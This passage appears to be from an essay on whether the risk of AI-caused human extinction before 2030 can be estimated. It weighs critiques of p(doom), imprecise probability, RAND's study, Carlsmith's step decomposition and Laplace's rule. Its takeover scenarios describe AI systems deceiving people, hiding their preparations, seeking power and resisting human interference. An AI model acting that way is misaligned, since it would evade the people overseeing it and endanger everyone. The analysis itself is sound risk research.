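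Even a forecaster with a good model has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the two 1% figures, which are guesses. The essay quotes Bostrom making this point about rare, severe risks, and concludes that anyone who follows his advice must end up with a guess.

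The alien comparison is a little unfair, because the XPT's forecasters did give reasons. A forecaster could also combine weak evidence from past cases, models and expert opinion, which is better than no evidence, but a sceptic couldn't check how the forecaster had weighed it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes the danger seriously, likewise says there is no standardized method for calculating p(doom). The argument is still right that no existing method lets a second team start from the same evidence and arrive at roughly the same number.

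### What a government has to justify

A government that acts on a probability has to justify it, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, because the government imposes burdens on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could justify the ban to those users with a p(doom).

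One reader of the essay objected that the same standard would exclude other warnings that governments should heed. If a large share of national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at around 5%, the reader argued, it would be absurd for ministers to ignore them because the figure was unscientific. The reader is right that expert worry counts as evidence, but as with Hinton's bus, 3% or 8% would convey that worry as well as 5%.

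The demand for public justification also concerns what a state may do rather than how large the risk is, so a probability could be accurate and still be a poor basis for restricting people's freedom.

### Whether the published estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easier to think AI could end in disaster. Among people who work on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, and people who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

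The XPT offers some support, since its AI experts had more ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did and gave higher probabilities. But people may join the movement because they have examined the arguments and found them convincing, which would produce the same pattern.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal, a sympathetic critic, describes two more ways that estimates can become too high. The first is "humility bias". An imaginary friend, Ed, is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. He says he knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to rule one out, and settles on 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty leads him to a figure about 700 times too high. The second is groupthink, which one XPT participant suspected around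 Ord's 10%. If the first well-known thinker to give a figure had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the lower figure might have become the moderate position.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is weaker. They say that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 5%. Her best report is the average, about 2.5%, nearly all of which comes from the even chance that the risk is 5%. That isn't an exaggeration, even though it looks high beside 0.02%, the midpoint of her two figures on a logarithmic scale.

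Other biases push estimates down. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and want to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that underestimates are possible but set them aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That rule is reasonable in a political debate, but it can't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. The suspicion that estimates are inflated is therefore a reason to distrust the high figures, but it doesn't establish a lower one.

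### Numbers and words

Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of how numbers mislead. They argue that experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They recommend that people drop the "charade of quantification" and, if they believe the risk is serious, say so in words.

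In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies, much as Karger does, that people who avoid numbers still judge probabilities, only less visibly. She works for Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases such as "highly likely", they interpreted the same words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor use such words when they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". They also imply a figure when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their own limit at roughly 0.015%.

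Hickman also thinks stating numbers shows why people disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while the second had given it an 80% chance and raises his only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies an initial risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. This error supports Hickman's case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the example had used "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely" instead.

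Forecasts can also record how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Unlike people forecasting human extinction, those forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

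It is also unclear how much harm precise numbers do. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), a study of national security professionals, notes that people often defend vague language by saying that precise probabilities could bias decisions, but that researchers have rarely tested this rigorously. Hickman seems to be right that a number communicates better than a phrase, but stating a guess clearly doesn't make it better justified.

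### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Englander accepted that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

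This reply seems correct. The failure of an argument for 10% isn't evidence for 0.01%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, makes a related complaint about colleagues who dismiss AI risk. It argues that it is unreasonable either to be confident that the danger is negligible or to think it real but not worth acting on. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons for opposing drastic measures in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Those reasons have to justify their position without the argument about unreliable forecasts.

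Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, raised a problem for both high and low estimates. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were certain they could deflect it. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake. The useful figure is the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, and without people there would be no AI at all. Anyone studying the risk before 2030 would therefore have to state which precautions they assume people will take.

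### Using a range of probabilities

If the evidence can't justify a single probability, a person could use a range instead. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities can't be given numerical values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Philosophers have since developed his idea into a theory of imprecise probability.

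Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* motivates this view with three urns, each holding 100 marbles. The first has 50 black marbles and 50 white, so the chance of drawing black is 50%. The second has black and white marbles in unknown proportions. For the third, you are told nothing about the colours. If you treat "black" and "not black" as equally likely for the third urn, you get a 50% chance of drawing black, but if you treat the colours named by the eleven basic English colour words as equally likely, you get about 9%. The evidence favours neither answer, so if you chose either number, you would be claiming knowledge you don't have.

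In place of a single probability function p, the theory uses a set of them, P. A person's credence in an event X is then the set of values that the members of P give it:

P(X) = {p(X) : p belongs to P}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's set of probability functions to a committee. Each member has precise probabilities and updates them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. The person considers X more likely than Y only if every member does.

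Suppose the members' probabilities run from one in a million to 5%, and they have to decide about the £1 million wall that would prevent £100 million of flood damage. The most optimistic member values its protection at £100 and the most pessimistic at £5 million, so the committee has no agreed reason either to build the wall or to refuse it. It could plan for the worst case and build, but the evidence doesn't settle how cautious it should be. The range is still enough to decide easier cases, since every member would reject the wall at £6 million and accept it at £50.

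Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when experts can't agree on a model or on the probabilities. They often look for policies that do reasonably well across the whole range of possibilities, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. This can work if such policies exist. But a town that buys only the protection that would be worthwhile if the risk were one in a million will be badly protected if the true risk is 5%.

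The philosopher Adam Elga objected that using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can permit foolish choices. For example, someone might be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of £5, but someone whose range for heads runs from 0 to 100% may see no reason to take either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers found a decision rule that forbids refusing both, and that Elga acknowledged this.

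### Why a wide range may never narrow

A more serious objection is that new evidence may not bring the estimates closer together. Suppose the committee sees evidence that is ten times more probable if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. The lowest estimate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the highest from 5% to about 34%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at both ends by ten, so they remain about 50,000 times apart. Reassuring evidence would likewise lower the odds at both ends by the same factor. Only very strong evidence would bring the percentages close together, provided the members agree on what it means.

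The problem is worse for someone who starts with no view at all. Vallinder imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. Most people would conclude that it is close to fair. But having no view is like being a committee whose members hold every possible starting opinion. One member might start out as sure of her view as if she had already seen a million flips, 90% of them heads. After the 1,000 new flips, she would still put the probability of heads at 89.96%. The members' probabilities would still cover everything between 0 and 100%, so the flips would not have narrowed the range at all.

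Excluding extreme starting views doesn't solve this. Vallinder proves that if the members start anywhere between, say, 10% and 90%, and none of them rules out any range of biases, the later range will still contain the whole original range, because members with moderate views can be just as slow to change.

A limit on stubbornness does work. If no member may start out as though she had seen more than 100 flips, the 1,000 real flips narrow the range to about 45–55%. However, whoever sets up the committee chooses the limit of 100, and no evidence supports it over 1,000 or 10,000. Vallinder argues that such limits give up the main attraction of imprecise probabilities, which is that they don't go beyond the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce accepts the result for the coin, reasoning that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how the flips should change her mind. Bradley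 (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem.

Giving a range for the probability of extinction before 2030 is therefore more honest than giving a single figure, but both ends of the range also need justifying. Researchers would have to explain why the top is 5% rather than 20%, and the methods that failed to justify a single number may not justify those limits either.

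### Probability and the confidence behind it

Policymakers also need to know how good the basis for a probability is, and they can't tell this from the number alone, as the coin and the tennis match showed. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separate the probability that a statement is true from the analyst's confidence that she has a sound basis for judging it. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with further investigation.

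In 2007, US intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the CIA director reported low confidence, and President Bush decided not to attack. In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates from 60% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Although this judgement was less certain than the one about Syria, Obama ordered a raid, partly because his advisers had run out of practical ways to learn more and there was little to gain by waiting.

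To test whether professionals use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officers and officials at the US National War College three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue. They varied the descriptions of confidence and changed the probability behind each decision, such as the chance that the hostages were in the building, by 15 percentage points. All three kinds of confidence affected the answers. Telling people that more investigation could change the estimate affected their willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any of their other judgements. The scenarios were short and written, but the results suggest that officials can use a probability that comes with an account of its weaknesses.

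Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction by AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely, which seems right for 2030 as well. They also say that hardly any evidence could change people's minds about the risk. If so, the forecasts resemble one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate is speculative and experts can reasonably disagree about it, but more study is unlikely to improve it in time, so a government gains little by waiting for a better number before it decides.

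## The view that analysis can limit or divide the risk without fixing a number

Researchers who can't justify a single probability may still be able to show that the risk is below some limit, or split it into smaller questions that are easier to answer. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, went further in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and tried to rule out extinction.

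### RAND's attempt to rule extinction out

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count a catastrophe that left survivors.

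This hypothesis is a good one to test because a single convincing scenario would refute it. But neither result would give a probability. If the team found such a scenario, they would know that extinction was possible but not how likely it was, and if they found none, somebody else might still find one.

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*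 (2025) quotes the team as concluding that they could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They considered extreme heating a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

The team thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

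Meeting these requirements would take time. The AI would have to hide its preparations until they were complete, then keep acting after society began to collapse, because isolated survivors would be the hardest people to reach. The infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down before the AI reached them. Even an AI that could eventually meet the requirements might not do so by 1 January 2030.

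Vermeer's team gave no probability. He says that forecasts of extinction by 2100 often fall between 0 and 10%, and that the team doubted such figures would help much in making policy or reducing risk. Their method couldn't have produced a probability, because they had left out whether an AI would try to wipe out humanity. They recommended measures that would also help with other dangers, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Vermeer also argues against stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The study alone can't support that conclusion, since weighing the benefits against the danger requires some idea of how large the danger is.

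If extinction requires all four conditions to be met, it can't be more probable than the least likely of them. Suppose engineers could show that there is less than a 1% chance of machines running power stations and data centres without people before 2030. The chance of AI causing extinction by then would also be below 1%, whatever anyone thinks about an AI's motives.

This limit depends on the engineers' 1% and on the claim that the requirement is necessary. RAND's report gives a reason to doubt that claim. According to The Sociable, the team noted that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural catastrophe, in which case the AI would not have to be running at the end. That is unlikely to happen by 2030, but it shows how easy it is to overlook an exception when calling a condition necessary.

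In reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

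This is a strong objection to taking comfort about the long run from RAND's study, but it matters much less for 2030. When a reader pressed this objection, the reply was that an AI in control would have billions of years and so be in no hurry. Such an AI has no obvious reason to kill everyone within the next 37 months.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to analyse the risk is to list the things that would have to happen and estimate the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers AI systems that can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of how power would help them. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each of six steps, on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened.

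| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
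| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the probability that they all happen:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5%. It includes outcomes in which people survive but never regain control of their future, so the chance of extinction by this route would be lower. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six numbers in the report unchanged.

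Readers can see from the list where they disagree with him and how much that changes the total. Someone who accepts everything except the 40% for the third step, and would put it at 80%, gets about 10% overall. Raising only the last step, even to 100%, would add less than half a percentage point to the total, but lowering it to 50% would cut the total to about 2.7%.

However, the total is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and says he gives them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would be even harder to discuss.

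### Dependent steps and omitted routes

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. If the chance of rain is 30% on Saturday and 30% on Sunday, multiplying gives a 9% chance of rain on both days. But wet weather often lasts. If rain on Saturday raises the chance for Sunday to 60%, the chance of rain on both days is 18%.

Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each of his probabilities assumes the earlier steps. But those steps are hard to imagine properly. By the fifth, the reader must picture a world in which AI has already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage despite warnings, regulation and the developers' own interest in preventing it. Anyone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a figure. Carlsmith lists this among the biases he worries about.

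The number of steps can also affect the answer. People are often reluctant to give anything a probability above, say, 90%. If every step gets 90%, six steps give 53% and twenty steps give 12%, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also warns that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

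Multiplying steps gives an upper limit on the risk only if every possible route to catastrophe passes through them, and Carlsmith's list leaves some routes out. People without strong incentives might still build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, so a catastrophe could occur even if the second step were false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this, which he calls "especially unprincipled". He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that remains under their control. His 5% is therefore closer to a minimum for his own view than to an upper limit on the risk.

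### The same method with a 2030 deadline

A version for extinction before 2030 needs only four steps. The inputs in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. As before, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems capable of overpowering humanity exist before 2030 | 5% | 60% |
| They act against human control | 2% | 40% |
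| They succeed | 1% | 30% |
| Everyone is dead before 1 January 2030 | 1% | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.00001% | 3.6% |

The low inputs give a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the high inputs give about 1 in 28. The inputs in each row differ by at most a factor of 50, but the differences multiply, so the results differ by a factor of 360,000. Dividing the question into steps has not brought the two sides closer together, since the XPT's superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of only 200.

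It does show what would change their minds. Suppose the person with the high inputs reads RAND's study, decides that reaching the last survivors would almost certainly take years, and lowers the final step from 50% to 1%. Her total then falls from 3.6% to about 0.07%. If everyone agreed that the final step is at most 1%, they would also have to accept that the risk by this route is below 1%, even if they agreed about nothing else.

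The low inputs are also uncertain. To give the final step 1%, a person has to suppose that an AI has already overpowered humanity within about three years. Such an AI would have moved far faster than she expected, so it might also kill the survivors faster than she expects. Researchers can measure what AI systems are able to do and whether they follow instructions in tests, but they have no comparable measurements for the last two steps.

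The four steps also leave out people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, which counts as "caused by AI" under the broad reading. To answer the full question, the analyst has to add the probability of every other route. If the other routes together have a one-in-a-million chance, they add ten times as much to the total as the four steps do with the low inputs.

### Ranges instead of single inputs

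An analyst who is unsure of the inputs can use a range for each step and calculate the resulting range of answers. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did this with steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Its author, who has a background in health economics, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The contest asked about catastrophe from AGI at any time, assuming somebody invents AGI, so the results aren't estimates of the risk before 2030.

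The essay reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least partly expert. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI out of human control. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of about 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which is calculated by multiplying them together and taking a root instead of adding them and dividing.

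A smaller example shows how 18.7% can turn into 1.6%. Suppose there are only two steps, and at each step, half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The mean of these products is still 25%, but their median and geometric mean are both 9%. High and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied, because after a 10% at one step, even 100% at the next can't raise the product above 10%.

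The median describes a typical result, which can be far from the overall chance of catastrophe. If four urns each hold 100 balls, of which 1, 9, 9 and 81 are black, a ball drawn from an urn chosen at random will be black 25% of the time, although three of the urns have fewer than 10 black balls. In the same way, if we treat each of the 5,000 results as equally likely to be the true risk, the chance of catastrophe is their mean, which should be close to the original 18.7%. The essay is right that most of its results are low, and it acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, but on its own assumptions 1.6% does not.

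The geometric mean is also very sensitive to answers near zero. A single result of zero would make it zero, however high the other 4,999 were. The essay's calculations use 1% in place of any answer of 0%, which affects the geometric mean far more than the ordinary mean.

Picking answers separately for each step also assumes that pessimism about one step is unrelated to pessimism about the next. In the two-step example, if the same people gave the high answers both times, half the results would be 1% and half would be 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. When respondents estimated the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%, a little above the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. This might be because the same people were pessimistic throughout, though the wording of the questions could also explain it.

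*'Dissolving' AI Risk* suggests that if the true risk is probably either low or very high, it is more useful to find out which than to refine the average. The best single clue in its results was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome everyone, and the paper recommends more research on whether people could contain such a system.

### A conditional claim without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares think most of this uncertainty is misplaced. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. Developers train today's systems instead of designing their goals directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that nobody intended. In their view,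 it would then have reasons to acquire resources and stop people from interfering, and it would win any conflict that followed.

They do not think they have to predict how an AI would win. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without predicting a single move. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because RAND could not find an easy way for AI to wipe out humanity. But the beginner's confidence depends on both players starting with the same pieces. If the grandmaster starts without a queen and both rooks, the result is less certain. An AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs may be in a similar position.

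Careful people can disagree widely about this. Carlsmith's last four factors multiply to about 10%, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if advanced systems become possible to build and people have strong incentives to build them. His systems don't have to be superintelligent, so the two claims are not directly comparable. Still, much of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build an AI that has the goals its developers want.

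Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 95%. If no other kind of AI could cause extinction, the probability before 2030 is:

P(superintelligence before 2030) × P(everyone dies before 2030, if superintelligence exists by then)

If the chance of superintelligence before 2030 is 1%, the probability of extinction by then is at most 0.95%, and if the chance is 50%, the probability is at most 47.5%. These are upper limits because a superintelligence built in November 2029 might not kill everyone until 2031. The book's argument doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive or how long it would then take to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the timing as much harder to predict than the outcome. Soares's separate estimate of more than 50% within a decade must include a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

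Their claim could still guide policy even though it gives no date. If it is true, nobody should build superintelligence with present methods in any year. A government would have to judge whether the argument is sound, but it wouldn't need to know the probability of extinction before 2030.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a careful study had produced the figure of one in ten million. Bostrom's point about models that may be wrong would still apply to it, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the study's argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not:

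P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A study can estimate P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but people want to know P(X), the chance of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The flawed case therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

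A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also occur where the stakes are high and the science is well developed. In 1954, physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to produce 4–8 megatons, but it produced 15 because their model left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

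Their main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would destroy the planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up even though the argument experts had relied on was flawed.

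Physicists have given even smaller figures for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. Even if the chance of an error in the reasoning were only one in a trillion, the real risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster were below about 10⁻²⁸ when the reasoning was wrong.

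When an estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it pushes it up, because almost any other value is higher. With an estimate near 50%, a mistake could just as easily have made it too high as too low. If there is a 90% chance that the report's one in a billion should stand and a 10% chance that the figure should be one in a million, the overall figure rises to about one in ten million. Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong.

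The possibility of error in the analysis makes very low estimates of AI risk much harder to defend than moderate ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the four-step calculation leaves out something important, and that the risk is 0.1% if it does. With the low inputs, the total rises from one in ten million to about one in 100,000. With the high inputs, a 1% chance of error can't move the total by more than about one percentage point. A study might therefore be able to limit the risk to below 1%, but not to below one in ten million. This adjustment doesn't produce a better estimate, because the 1% and the 0.1% are guesses too.

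The remedy is to find separate arguments for the same conclusion, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate the others. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would decay, that any which did not decay would behave differently from dangerous ones, and that if such black holes were harmful, they would already have destroyed existing stars. Someone who thinks extinction before 2030 is very unlikely can similarly argue both that sufficiently powerful AI will not exist by then and that killing everyone would take too long. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong would be 1%. But the arguments are not fully independent, because both could fail if AI improves much faster than anyone expects.

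### An assumption that became an estimate

In April 2016, The Atlantic said that extinction events were more than five times as dangerous to the average person as car crashes. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email from a specialist in risk communication to a journalist, traces the claim to the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year in order to decide how much weight to give future generations. It did not present the figure as a measurement of the risk.

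The Global Priorities Project, which published a report on global catastrophes that year, wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was just about accurate. But a full-page quotation in the report called the figure an "estimate" and added the comparison with car crashes. The Atlantic built its article around that comparison. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the project published a correction and got The Atlantic to change its article.

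In 2004, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many news reports called this the agency's prediction. The same could easily happen to a figure for extinction by AI. Over 37 months, Stern's assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 0.3%. That looks like a plausible answer to the question about 2030, but it covers every cause of extinction, and nobody estimated it.

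The Atlantic's correction also got the number wrong, describing the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year. That is 1%, ten times the figure in the Stern Review.

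## What past events can tell us about an event that has never happened

AI has never wiped out humanity, but that doesn't make the probability zero, because every kind of disaster that has happened was once unprecedented. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the probability of an event even if it has never happened.

### What an empty record implies

Laplace's rule assumes that an event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening in every year. It also assumes that, before we look at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n years without the event is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m years without it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that a clear record of n years will last another m years. Subtracting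 the result from 1 gives:

P(at least one event in the next m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

If a bus company has gone 7 years without a fatal accident, the rule gives a 2/10, or 20%, chance of at least one in the next 2 years.

For extinction before 2030, m is about 3. But the rule doesn't specify when to start counting the clear years, and the table shows how much this matters.

| Start of the record | Clear years | Chance of extinction in the next 3 years |
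|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field in 1956 | 70 | 4% |
| Release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 4 | 37.5% |

All three rows use the same fact, that humanity still exists, yet the highest answer is 37,500 times the lowest. The whole difference comes from the choice of starting point.

None of the three starting points is clearly right. Counting from the origin of our species includes almost 300,000 years in which there was no AI. Counting from 1956 includes decades in which AI programs had no means of killing everyone. Even the years since 2022 may not be relevant if the danger comes from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. In that case there are no years to count, and the rule gives 3/4, or 75%.

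That 75% comes entirely from the assumption that every value of p is equally likely, which amounts to a 50% chance of extinction in the first year. Data from 1,000 coin flips would outweigh such an assumption, but with four years of data or none, the assumption largely determines the result.

### Choosing what to count

Forecasters can count things other than years. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible comparisons for superhuman AGI. He calls this a rough, non-academic exercise. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within ten years, based on five reference classes. He gave more weight in the averages to the comparisons he found more convincing.

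| Reference class | Average | Range | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more intelligent or invasive species arrived | 1.6% | 0–16.5% | People can design AI, but the animals could not design their competitors |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.001% | 0–0.01% | An AI might pursue people deliberately and adapt to their defences |
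| Earlier inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 3.6% | 0.5–5.9% | How AI differs from those inventions |
| AI systems so far | 0.01% | 0–0.1% | Future systems may be far more capable |
| Products with serious defects, such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | near 0–58.5% | A defective car does not threaten the whole species |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 3,000. They also cover the first ten years after superhuman AGI arrives, rather than the period before 2030. To use them, a forecaster would have to multiply them by the chance that superhuman AGI arrives before 2030, then reduce the result again because fewer than ten years would remain.

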